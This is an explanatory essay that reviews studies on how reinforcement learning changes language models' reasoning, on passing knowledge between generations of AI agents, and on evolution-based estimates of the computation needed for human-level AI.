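Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the model, the training problems and the test. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and a Gemma model with 12 billion on 48,000 mathematics problems, then gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem in six tests. The table shows Qwen's results.

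| Test | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73% → 87% | 98% → 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20% → 26% | 63% → 64% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37% → 46% | 100% → 97% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |

Several of these rows provide little evidence about the dispute. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a model that varies its answers will almost certainly give the right one within 1,024 attempts. Each AIME row covers only 30 questions. The fall on AIME 2024 came from two questions, one that the base model had answered correctly three times and another that it had answered correctly once. The rise on AIME 2025 came from two other questions. Cheng and colleagues calculate that changes this small could easily be due to chance. The same caution applies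 to the AIME results in the other studies.

BoxNet is better evidence because its problems are hard to solve by luck. The model has to plan a series of moves that brings coloured boxes to their targets. The training problems were all mathematical, yet the share of BoxNet problems that Qwen could solve rose by half. Gemma's share rose from 16% to 30%, even though its accuracy in a single attempt fell.

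On one BoxNet problem, the original Gemma model failed all 1,024 attempts, while the trained model succeeded in 749 of 1,024. The original model's true success rate could still have been up to about 0.29%, but even then training made success roughly 250 times as likely, so for practical purposes this was a new ability. In one pair of plans that the researchers compared, the original model delivered only the red box, while the trained model delivered all three boxes and included an extra move that the blue box needed first.

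Training could destroy abilities just as completely. One programming problem was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first. After training on mathematics and code together, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. On another programming problem, the same training raised the number of successes from 0 to 74.

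Cheng and colleagues explain both results by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out:

P(success) = Σ P(strategy) × P(correct answer | strategy)

The sum covers the strategies that can work for the problem. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that earned rewards in training more likely, and this preference carries over to similar problems. The model may then solve some new problems for the first time because they need a favoured strategy, and stop solving others that need a neglected one. The researchers prove that, in a simplified model, both can happen while the set of available strategies stays the same. A rise in pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that a model has invented a new strategy.

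The same explanation fits the mixed effects on other kinds of work. After mathematics training, Qwen's score on a different planning test rose from 54% to 66%, but its score on using software tools fell from 31% to 23%. In one case, Qwen had to request facts about axolotls with a single command. It gave the correct command but failed because it then generated a made-up continuation of the exchange and repeated the command. Gemma, with the same training, got better at using tools and worse at the planning test. Practice in one subject evidently doesn't reliably produce general improvement, and developers may not know which skills it will damage until they test them.

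### Looking for new methods

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods Qwen used before and after mathematics training. They took 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions. Another language model described the approach, or "route", in every response and grouped those that used the same one. The trained model varied its methods less, averaging 2.66 routes per question, down from 3.24. However, 487 of its 3,840 responses (12.7%) used a route that didn't appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

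Sixteen responses are far too few to show that a route is new. A route that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time, and one that it uses 1% of the time will be missing 85% of the time. A second batch of 16 responses from the base model would also contain some routes that were missing from the first, and the 12.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how many.

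One of the researchers' own examples supports the same conclusion. The problem is to find where one pattern appears in a text close to another pattern. All 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to check. Binary search is a better method, but it is a standard one, and the base model used it in half of its responses to another problem. Training taught the model when to use binary search, or at least to use it more often.

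*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a base model with its RL-trained version token by token. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the full gain.

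Starting every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Most of the remaining gain came from later choices that simple rules couldn't reproduce. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Pausing to check helps when something may be wrong, but otherwise it interrupts sound reasoning. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers more strongly didn't help on AIME either. This is evidence against the simplest version of the sceptical view, in which reinforcement learning only strengthens what the base model already prefers.

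The paper's subtitle refers to "a few decisions", but 4% of an answer that averages about 6,200 tokens is roughly 250 tokens. About three-quarters of the changes the researchers classified were ordinary rewordings, and nobody knows how many of the 250 mattered.

With 256 attempts, the combined model also solved more problems (67.5%) than the trained model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%), although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. This suggests that a model can gain better judgement without the loss of variety seen in Yue and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning.

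Together, these experiments support a position between the two sides. In models of this size, reinforcement learning mostly changes which known methods a model chooses and how reliably it carries them out. That can be enough for a model to solve problems it could not solve before, especially long ones. But the starting point still matters a great deal. In the chess study, too, extra pretraining often did more than reinforcement learning to widen the range of puzzles a model could solve.

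The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion weights, and the training runs were short by commercial standards, so the experiments are weak evidence about what the largest developers can achieve.

### Passing on culture or adding to it

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell and two colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that people should think of large models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print or libraries, rather than as intelligent agents. On this view, a large model lets people use what others have already found out. This can change a society profoundly, as printing did, but the model doesn't make discoveries itself, just as a library doesn't.

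In earlier work with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, Gopnik contrasted imitation with innovation. In one task, participants had to choose from a few objects to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but a teapot is more useful because one can trace round its base. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, while several of the language models available at the time chose it much less often. Developers have since released far stronger models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between imitation and innovation is still useful.

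If Henrich is right, most of what makes people capable also comes from others, so being a cultural technology is less of a limitation than it sounds. Most people never discover anything new to humanity, but they are still generally intelligent and can work out things that are new to them, such as how an unfamiliar machine works. So a system could qualify as AGI under the intermediate definition in section one without adding to human culture, as long as it could deal with unfamiliar tasks.

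The unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to testing this. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which is hard to explain as retrieval of stored solutions. It scored 99.9% with the adapter, which suggests that much of its remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had already worked out. That is a real weakness in an agent, but it is different from being unable to learn the rules. However, people designed the games and already knew the solutions, so the score is better evidence of adaptability than of innovation.

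Mathematics offers a more direct test of innovation, because a new proof can be checked. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A successful check confirms only that the formal statement is true. Mathematicians still have to decide whether that statement matches the manuscript's claim, and whether the result is new and important.

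If even a modest share of the manuscripts pass those further tests, the general claim that large models only transmit culture will be wrong. Gopnik and Farrell could reply that the model recombined methods people had invented. But human mathematicians do this too, and Wang and colleagues' arithmetic shows how much reliable recombination could achieve.

Neither result shows what reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about how it trained these models for anyone to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of more or better pretraining text, more computation for each answer, or human choices about which problems to attempt. Some systems also combine a language model with an evolutionary search, which may explain part of their results. A cleaner test would be to pretrain a model only on text written before a known discovery, such as the double-slit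 experiment, and then see whether reinforcement learning could get it to make that discovery.

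## Passing knowledge between generations of AI agents

If AI agents could pass such discoveries on to later agents and build up a culture of their own, they might keep improving after useful human text ran out.

To accumulate knowledge across generations, agents have to discover things, pass them on accurately, choose what is worth copying, and retain it. A small weakness in one of these can have a large effect. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) models a chain of learners in which each passes its beliefs to the next through a channel of limited capacity. In this model, a difference of a fraction of a bit in capacity can determine whether knowledge keeps accumulating or plateaus. Henrich's model of copying errors has a similar threshold.

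Copying a trained network is easy, but the copy has the original's bad habits as well as its skills, and copying doesn't combine what two networks have learned. To combine their knowledge, one agent has to learn from the other's behaviour, writing or worked examples, much as people do.

### Learning from a demonstrator

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) studied a single transfer of knowledge. An agent moved around a simulated landscape and earned points for visiting several spheres in the right order, which it had to discover. It lost a point for visiting a wrong sphere. During training, a scripted expert that knew the order moved around the same landscape but disappeared from time to time.

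The agent got no reward for copying. It first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route after the expert had gone. In a simple version of the task, it eventually learned to find the correct order of the spheres by experiment and to travel the route more efficiently than the expert. Agents that trained without an expert instead learned to avoid the spheres altogether, because wrong guesses lost them points.

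After training, the agent could learn a new order for visiting the spheres from one demonstration, including a human's, without any change to its weights. When two directions round the spheres were equally good, every circuit it completed in 1,000 trials went in the direction it had been shown. But it was poor at choosing what to copy, and followed wrong demonstrations too, because it had met only near-perfect experts in training. The test with people was very limited, because the only human demonstrator was a member of the research team.

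### Several generations in a row

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) linked such handovers into a chain in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They tested in two ways whether G generations, each with T steps of experience, would produce better agents than a single lifetime of G × T steps.

In the first, the network's weights stay fixed after an initial period of training, and only its internal memory of recent events changes. Each new agent starts with an empty memory and gets several trials at an unfamiliar task, while a member of the previous generation demonstrates what it learned. If there are K trials, numbered from 0, the chance of seeing the demonstrator at any step of trial k is

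p = 1 − k/(K − 1)

With four trials, this is 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%, so the agent can begin by imitating but has to finish alone. The memory of the agent that does best in the last trial then provides the demonstration for the next generation.

The initial training has to teach agents how to learn from others, so the researchers used an artificial expert that could see the solution but made mistakes. On one task, agents trained with a very accurate expert later accumulated less knowledge, probably because they had learned to rely on it instead of exploring. Agents trained with a nearly random expert never learned to use demonstrations well.

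In the second method, a generation is a whole training run. Each new network starts with random weights and learns by reinforcement learning in an environment that also contains the previous generation. The chance of seeing the older agents falls steadily from 100% to zero during the run. Agents get rewards only for their own success, so they have to learn how much copying helps.

The researchers used three tasks. In the first, agents had to learn a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In the second, they had to reach goals in a hidden order on a 7×7 grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of them. The third was the travelling salesperson problem, in which an agent looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The researchers hid some or all of the cities' positions.

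In both versions, later generations beat agents that had learned for a single lifetime. On the digit task with new weights, the second generation did better than an agent that had trained for the length of five generations. The long-lived agent had settled too early on a poor strategy, a tendency called primacy bias. A new agent avoids this because it starts with fresh weights, but it can still watch agents from earlier generations.

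A single network also improved when the researchers periodically re-randomised its last two layers, so part of the benefit of generations came from starting again. Combining these resets with generations worked best.

The comparison somewhat favors culture because each generation contained three to eight agents, but the formula counts the experience of only one. Choosing the best of eight learners raises the score even if none of them learned anything from earlier generations. On the salesperson task with fixed weights, the agent that was supposed to learn over a long lifetime made no meaningful progress, so the researchers showed results only for one trained on shorter lifetimes.

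The gains also didn't always continue. On the salesperson task with new weights, two generations beat a single agent that learned for as long as five generations, but later generations improved much less. The tasks are also small and have a best possible score, so even a perfect culture would eventually stop improving at them. The experiments show that successive generations of reinforcement learners can improve past a point where a single learner would have stopped, but not that the improvement could go on for long in a richer world.

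### Notes passed between language models

Language models can pass on knowledge in words, which is usually much quicker than demonstrating it. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built game-playing agents that combine a predecessor's advice with their own experience. If T is a theory of the game's rules, E is the agent's experience and L is the advice, then

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

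P(T) is how plausible the theory was at the start, P(E | T) is how well it explains what has happened in the game, and P(L | T) is how likely a player who believed it would have been to give that advice. An agent told to avoid yellow objects can do so without first being killed by one, and can stop if they turn out to be harmless. In tests on ten games, advice helped both people and these agents learn faster and take fewer risks.

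In a 2021 experiment, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had people play unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, ran a similar comparison with six language models and got a less encouraging result. He built 56 small worlds with invented names and hidden rules. A 300-character note could state the rules, and agents given such a note nearly always did well. He then compared one agent that played eight lives in a world and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each and inherited only a 300-character note.

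All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. The eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life for four of the models, and in about its third life for the other two. The chains were still improving at the end.

Liu then changed what the agents could read. The table shows the average results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four lives in the ten worlds where it lost most.

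| What each new life started with | What the writer of the note could read | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The previous note and the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every earlier life | (no note) | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own full history | (no note) | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent caused no loss as long as the new agent could read the full record. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. An agent can discover some rules only by comparing several lives. An agent that has seen one life doesn't know which odd details matter, so it leaves them out of its summary, and the next agent can't compare them with what it sees.

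The notes fit this explanation. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Changing the writer's instructions hardly helped, but increasing the length limit from 300 to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for unexplained observations.

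Choosing the ten worst worlds exaggerates the loss, since some of them were among the worst only by chance. Over all 56 worlds, the ordinary chain scored 3.77, the chain whose writers saw the full record scored 4.16, and the single agent scored 4.41. Liu has not released his code, and he doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in real work.

These results can be reconciled with those of Cook and colleagues. Their long-lived learner could get stuck, at least when it was changing its weights, so starting fresh helped. Liu's single agent could reread everything that had happened, so it had less to gain from a fresh start, and the short notes left out evidence. People need new generations because they die, but machines don't, so developers can start a new generation when an old learner is stuck and keep the full record whether or not they do.

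Change from one generation to the next can also be for the worse. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game about giving to others. After each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation and payoffs rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but didn't reliably rise among Gemini 1.5 agents, and cooperation fell among GPT-4o agents. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that the models tended to drift towards certain strategies when they wrote new ones. These models are old, but the same problem applies to newer ones, because a group's habits may change either because they work or because they are easy for the models to repeat.

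### Groups that check and share

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) is the most direct attempt to combine all four parts of a cumulative culture. Four small language models, each with 1 to 4 billion weights, separately solved the same generated problems. The group kept a solution only if all the other models judged it correct, and then favoured the solutions they judged clearest. Every so often, each model trained on the group's stored solutions.

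Across four tests, mostly of mathematics, the models' average score rose from 41.5% to 54.8%. Zhuang then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before the group started | 41.5% |
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without the shared store of solutions | 49.6% |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5% |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8% |

Without checking, the models ended up worse than they started. Mistakes evidently spread through the group as easily as good ideas. The full system improved from round to round, and a mixed group did better than groups of similar-sized models, but it too levelled off. The models were small, so stronger ones may have less to gain from one another.

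*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing among agents that improve their own software. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that organises its work, and the agent can rewrite the program. In one version, agents read one another's successful changes and records of failures. In the other, agents read only those from their own line of descent. With the same number of agents, the sharing group solved 71.0% of a set of software problems and the isolated lines solved 56.7%. The researchers switched to a stronger language model for the last third of both runs. This explains a good deal of the sharing group's rise from 20%, but not the gap between the two versions, since both got the same upgrade.

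Weaker agents can also benefit from discoveries they couldn't have made themselves. In *GlossoGen* (2026), only sufficiently strong models could develop a new language together, but some of these languages could be passed on to weaker models.

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to an open-ended culture. Its agents live for a limited time on a grid, where they gather energy, reproduce and write texts that remain after they die. Later agents built on these texts, producing branching families of related texts, and some groups tried to set up rules and divide the work. The researchers used another language model to interpret much of this. The agents had no set task, so it is hard to tell whether the later texts were better or only longer and more elaborate. All the agents had also learned about rules and institutions from human text before the simulation began, so some of this culture probably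 came from humans.

### Can a population keep giving itself something to learn?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that interacting agents could solve the problem of a single learner no longer finding anything new. With ordinary exploration methods, a designer has to decide how to divide an agent's effort between using what it knows and trying new things, and which new things are interesting. In a population, an agent that uses what it knows can create something new for all the others to learn. The researchers call the result "compounding innovation".

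Crowding, relationships and language each change what agents experience, and so give them new data to learn from. If too many animals eat the same food, looking for another kind becomes worthwhile, without anyone having to reward curiosity. Researchers have reproduced this in simulations where groups of agents grow or shrink with their success. Relationships add problems such as deciding whom to trust and detecting cheats. Language lets a group store what it learns outside any one brain and divide work among specialists.

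They acknowledge that many simulated populations settle into a fixed pattern or a cycle, and that copying can't produce new behaviour because agents can only copy what already exists. They also acknowledge that close cooperation may make the individual members simpler, as happened in some social insects, whose specialised castes have smaller brains. Each mechanism has had only partial success, and they propose combining them.

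This makes the proposal hard to refute, because one can blame any failure on something the population lacked. A fair test would give a population and a single learner the same environment and the same total amount of computation. It would count against the proposal if the single learner did as well, or if the population also stalled with plenty left to discover. It would count in favour if the population kept learning useful things long after the single learner had stopped, and then stalled when the researchers prevented its members from affecting one another. None of the experiments above ran long enough, in a rich enough world, to settle this.

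The new data also has to be about something useful. A population of agents could go on forever inventing fashions, insults and ways of cheating at its own games. Human culture contains plenty of these, but people also had to solve practical problems such as catching seals. Agents in a closed simulation can learn only about one another and the facts its designers put there. They could become experts in each other and still know little about medicine, so they would need to test their ideas in the outside world or with a strict verifier such as a proof checker.

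### Learning from model output

The texts that agents write may also be poor training data for their successors. In a 2023 paper cited by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned, a problem called model collapse.

Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 documents for its successor, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns about the disease and can't pass that knowledge on. A topic that appears in one document out of ten is almost certain to survive. Over many generations, only the common material remains.

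This example assumes that each generation's output replaces the earlier documents. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers are more likely to add new output to the data they already have. In a simple statistical model, they proved that errors keep growing if new output replaces the old data, but stay below a fixed limit if it is added to the old data. Small language models behaved similarly. If new output were added in the example, the original thousand documents would remain, so the disease couldn't disappear from the data entirely.

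This is a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, since developers can keep human text in the training data. But keeping errors below a limit doesn't by itself produce progress. A model's unchecked output contains nothing that the model didn't already have, apart from mistakes and lucky guesses, and somebody or something has to separate the lucky guesses from the mistakes. The proof checker did this for AlphaProof, and the other models did it less reliably for Zhuang's group. Model output is therefore most promising as a source of new knowledge in subjects where good checks take little effort.

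### Learning on the job

Training a network on a new task can also make its performance on an old task collapse, because the training changes weights that the old task depends on. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting, and Qwen's loss of skill with software tools after mathematics training is a milder case.

A second problem is that a network may gradually lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 with networks that learned thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. In one case, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler model's. Re-randomising a tiny share of the least-used units during training largely prevented the decline. This is a gentler version of the resets that helped Cook and colleagues' agents.

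Sutton and Javed think the real world is too big for any earlier training to cover, so they want agents that keep changing their own weights while acting.

Most developers currently leave the weights fixed while the model works instead, have it save notes and tools, and use some of its records to train the next model. Keeping the weights fixed avoids forgetting during the job. Thousands of copies can read the same note, and people can inspect it and delete it if it is wrong. Models can share useful tools in the same way, as when Claude Opus 4.6's code library helped weaker models write Brainfuck.

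But a note contains only what its writer understood, and the full record soon becomes too long to read. An agent that produced 100,000 words every working day would have about 25 million after a year. It would have to search or summarise them, and searching is difficult when it doesn't yet know which details matter. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into words, so a written guide is a poor substitute for practice.

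Including the experience in the next training run avoids some of these problems. In Zhuang's experiment, training on the stored solutions helped more than keeping them available. But retraining a large model is expensive and may take months, while a human apprentice is expected to learn from a mistake by the next day. Many customers also won't let a developer train on their private records.

If notes, tools and regular retraining are enough, developers already have most of what they need to build a machine that improves with experience, and the remaining work is largely engineering. If Sutton and Javed are right, developers still need a learning method that nobody has yet made work at scale, and more computing power alone won't provide it.

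## What it would cost to repeat evolution

If nobody can design the learning method that Sutton and Javed want, a developer could in principle search for it blindly, as evolution did. The evolutionary argument is that a computer search with as much computation as evolution used should also be able to produce human-level intelligence, and that engineers should need less because they can choose what to select for. The argument appeals to forecasters because the search doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence.

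### Counting evolution's operations

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to work out how much computation that would be. Her draft report asked what it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using the methods of the time. Epoch AI, a research institute, explains in a summary that she treated the human brain as proof that such training is possible, then asked how much computation had gone into "training" the brain. One of her answers counts all the activity in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons:

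10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The number of seconds comes from the date when animals split from other complex life, which Cotra put at about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded down.

Most animals are nematodes, tiny worms that live almost everywhere. Estimates of how many are alive at any time range from 10²⁰ to 10²², and Cotra used 10²¹. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she assumed that each worm performs 10,000 operations a second, or about 10²⁵ for all of them together. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ each, perform slightly less, and there were no people for nearly all of evolutionary history. Cotra therefore assumed that the average animal in that history was about as simple as a nematode.

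Uncertainty about the worm population alone could make the total ten times larger or smaller. Converting nervous activity into arithmetic operations is even more uncertain. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, who review the estimate and its critics in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that published figures for the human brain run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Cotra treated 10⁴¹ FLOP as the middle of a very wide range. She gave a 10% probability that the computation needed would be around this size and another 10% that it would be larger.

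Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. Repeating evolution would take about five million billion times as much, which means GPT-4's training used as much computation as two seconds of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt take this as a reason to doubt the estimate for evolution, since two seconds of evolution wouldn't have improved anything. But GPT-4 learned from human text, so it started with much of what evolution and culture had already produced. Its success is better evidence of how much computation that inheritance saves than of how little a developer would need to search from scratch.

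### The computation in one lifetime

Cotra also estimated how much computation a brain performs while one person grows up. She counted 32 years, or about a billion seconds, to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This lifetime estimate is 10¹⁷ times smaller than the evolutionary total because it leaves out everything that happened before birth. A machine could learn with that little computation only if engineers could give it a starting design as good as a newborn's brain, or if the starting design mattered very little.

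Cotra thought the raw figure was much too low, because babies probably arrive with some built-in grasp of faces, objects and language, and machines of the time needed far more practice than people. She calculated that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. She therefore multiplied the figure by about 1,000. She then ruled out, or gave less probability to, amounts of computation that companies had already used or could easily afford, since nobody had built a transformative model with them. This raised her middle estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave the approach a probability of only 5%. The raw figure did prove too low for current methods, since GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much computation as one lifetime without producing a system that learns as a person does.

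Another of Cotra's estimates, about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, lies between these two. Evolution had to store its results in the genome, which holds only about 750 megabytes. The estimate assumes that engineers could search for a design that compact and test each candidate over a long period of learning. But Cotra doubted that they could find one quickly, because nobody knows how the genome's instructions produce a working brain.

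### Animals need a world to live in

Many people use 10⁴¹ as an upper bound, meaning that a developer with that much computation would almost certainly succeed. Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that this estimate includes neurons but leaves out their surroundings. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a developer would have to simulate that too. DeepMind needed almost no computation to simulate a Go board when training AlphaGo, but simulating a planet could take far more.

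Sempere gives two examples of what a simulated world might require. Minecraft runs on hardware that can perform about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. A £1.2 billion weather-forecasting supercomputer, which simulates only the atmosphere, can perform 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Both are far less than the 10²⁵ FLOP per second that Cotra allowed for the animals. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running Minecraft for a billion years would add only about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to the total.

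But this calculation assumes that 10²¹ worms share a single copy of Minecraft. If every worm needed its own copy, the environment would require 50 million times as much computation as the neurons, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Nobody knows how detailed a worm's environment has to be, so it could account for a negligible share of the total computation or nearly all of it.

One reply is to spread the computation over the Earth's surface. If the developer used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second on the environment, less than half as much as on the animals, each 10-metre by 10-metre square would get almost 10¹² FLOP per second, about as much as a good graphics card. That should be enough to simulate a detailed landscape that large animals could see and walk through. But each square would also contain about 200 million worms, leaving 4,000 FLOP per second to simulate everything each worm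 touches and tastes.

Cotra expected simulating the environment to take a manageable amount of computation. She pointed out that video games and the AI agents that play them use roughly similar amounts. If that holds for richer worlds, the environment would about double the total, a small change to an estimate this uncertain. She also thought that very abstract worlds, such as mathematical ones, might take little computation to run and still support intelligent agents. Sempere accepts that the environment could add little computation, but he argues that the estimate is weaker as a bound until somebody works out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve.

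Ahuja and Schmidt describe a related criticism by Jennifer Lin, who argues that a developer would also need to give simulated brains bodies, with senses and limbs through which the environment can affect them. She adds that the search has to include brains as complicated as real ones, whose wiring changes during life and whose signals run in many directions. If the developer's program could only produce simpler networks, and no such network could be generally intelligent, the search would fail however much computation it used.

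*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection much further. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a good heart or stomach can matter as much as a good brain. The post therefore argues that a true upper bound should include every relevant atom, and allows one operation per second for each:

10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms each × 10⁶ for other life and surroundings × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

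The post gives 10⁷⁰, but its numbers multiply to 10⁶⁰. The estimate is a reasonable warning that neurons weren't the only things that mattered, but a poor guide to what engineers would have to do. They have no reason to simulate digestion atom by atom, and there weren't ten billion people for most of the past 600 million years. The post accepts that AI developers probably won't reach this limit.

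Engineers could also use much less computation than evolution did. The worm population is as large as the world's soil and water can support, which is probably far larger than evolution needed. If a population a million times smaller had evolved equally well, the nervous systems would have used 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹. Natural selection was also a very noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal could easily die in a flood. A developer could test for intelligence directly. Letting each simulated animal learn during its life can also shorten the search. But smaller populations try fewer mutations per generation, so they would need more generations, which would offset some of the reduction in computation.

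### An estimate from sunlight

The forecaster Ege Erdil tried to avoid counting animals by asking how much computation the Earth's energy could have paid for. The calculation uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is a physical constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil started with 4 × 10²⁴ joules of energy a year, enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits. He then reduced this for several reasons:

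- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin, which raises the minimum energy by the same factor.
- Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the minimum.
- Evolution used perhaps a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy available.

These corrections leave about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. That is 10,000 times Cotra's estimate.

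Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy people use. They assumed that a person turns energy into computation more efficiently than the average sunlit patch of rock or sea, so using human efficiency should overstate how much computation evolution could have done. Their upper bounds were 1.67 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the whole body's energy use and 6.07 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the brain's alone. Their best guesses were 1.79 × 10³⁷ and 8.67 × 10³⁷ FLOP, respectively.

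These figures look too low. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. A billion years of energy at Erdil's rate is 4 × 10³³ joules, enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ operations. That is more than three million times Ahuja and Schmidt's published bound for the brain. Unless their spreadsheet starts from very different inputs, the method gives a looser upper bound than Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt released the work as an unpolished draft, so an error like this wouldn't be surprising.

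| What the estimate counts | Source | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One brain from birth to age 32 | Cotra | 10²⁴ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy from the Sun, at human efficiency | Ahuja and Schmidt, as published | 1.67 × 10⁴⁰ to 6.07 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy from the Sun, with Erdil's corrections | Erdil | 10⁴⁵ |
| Every relevant atom | *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | 10⁶⁰ |

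A limit based on energy also can't show what a simulation would require because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. For example, a computer can easily use more energy to simulate a falling leaf than the leaf releases as it falls.

### Will engineers follow evolution's path?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks these comparisons are mostly useless. In a 2021 essay he argued that engineers will use computation in a completely different way from evolution, so we can learn almost nothing about how much they will need from how much evolution used. He thinks people liked the evolutionary approach mainly because it let them avoid saying how a mind works. Ahuja and Schmidt relate an analogy by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a Victorian scientist tries to predict the first spaceship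 by plotting the growth of ocean liners. The method fails because spaceflight depended on rockets, which nobody could have predicted from the size of ships.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the estimates. His main point was that if an expensive method would work, its cost is an upper limit on the cost of success, even if people end up using a cheaper method. He had already argued this in an earlier post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

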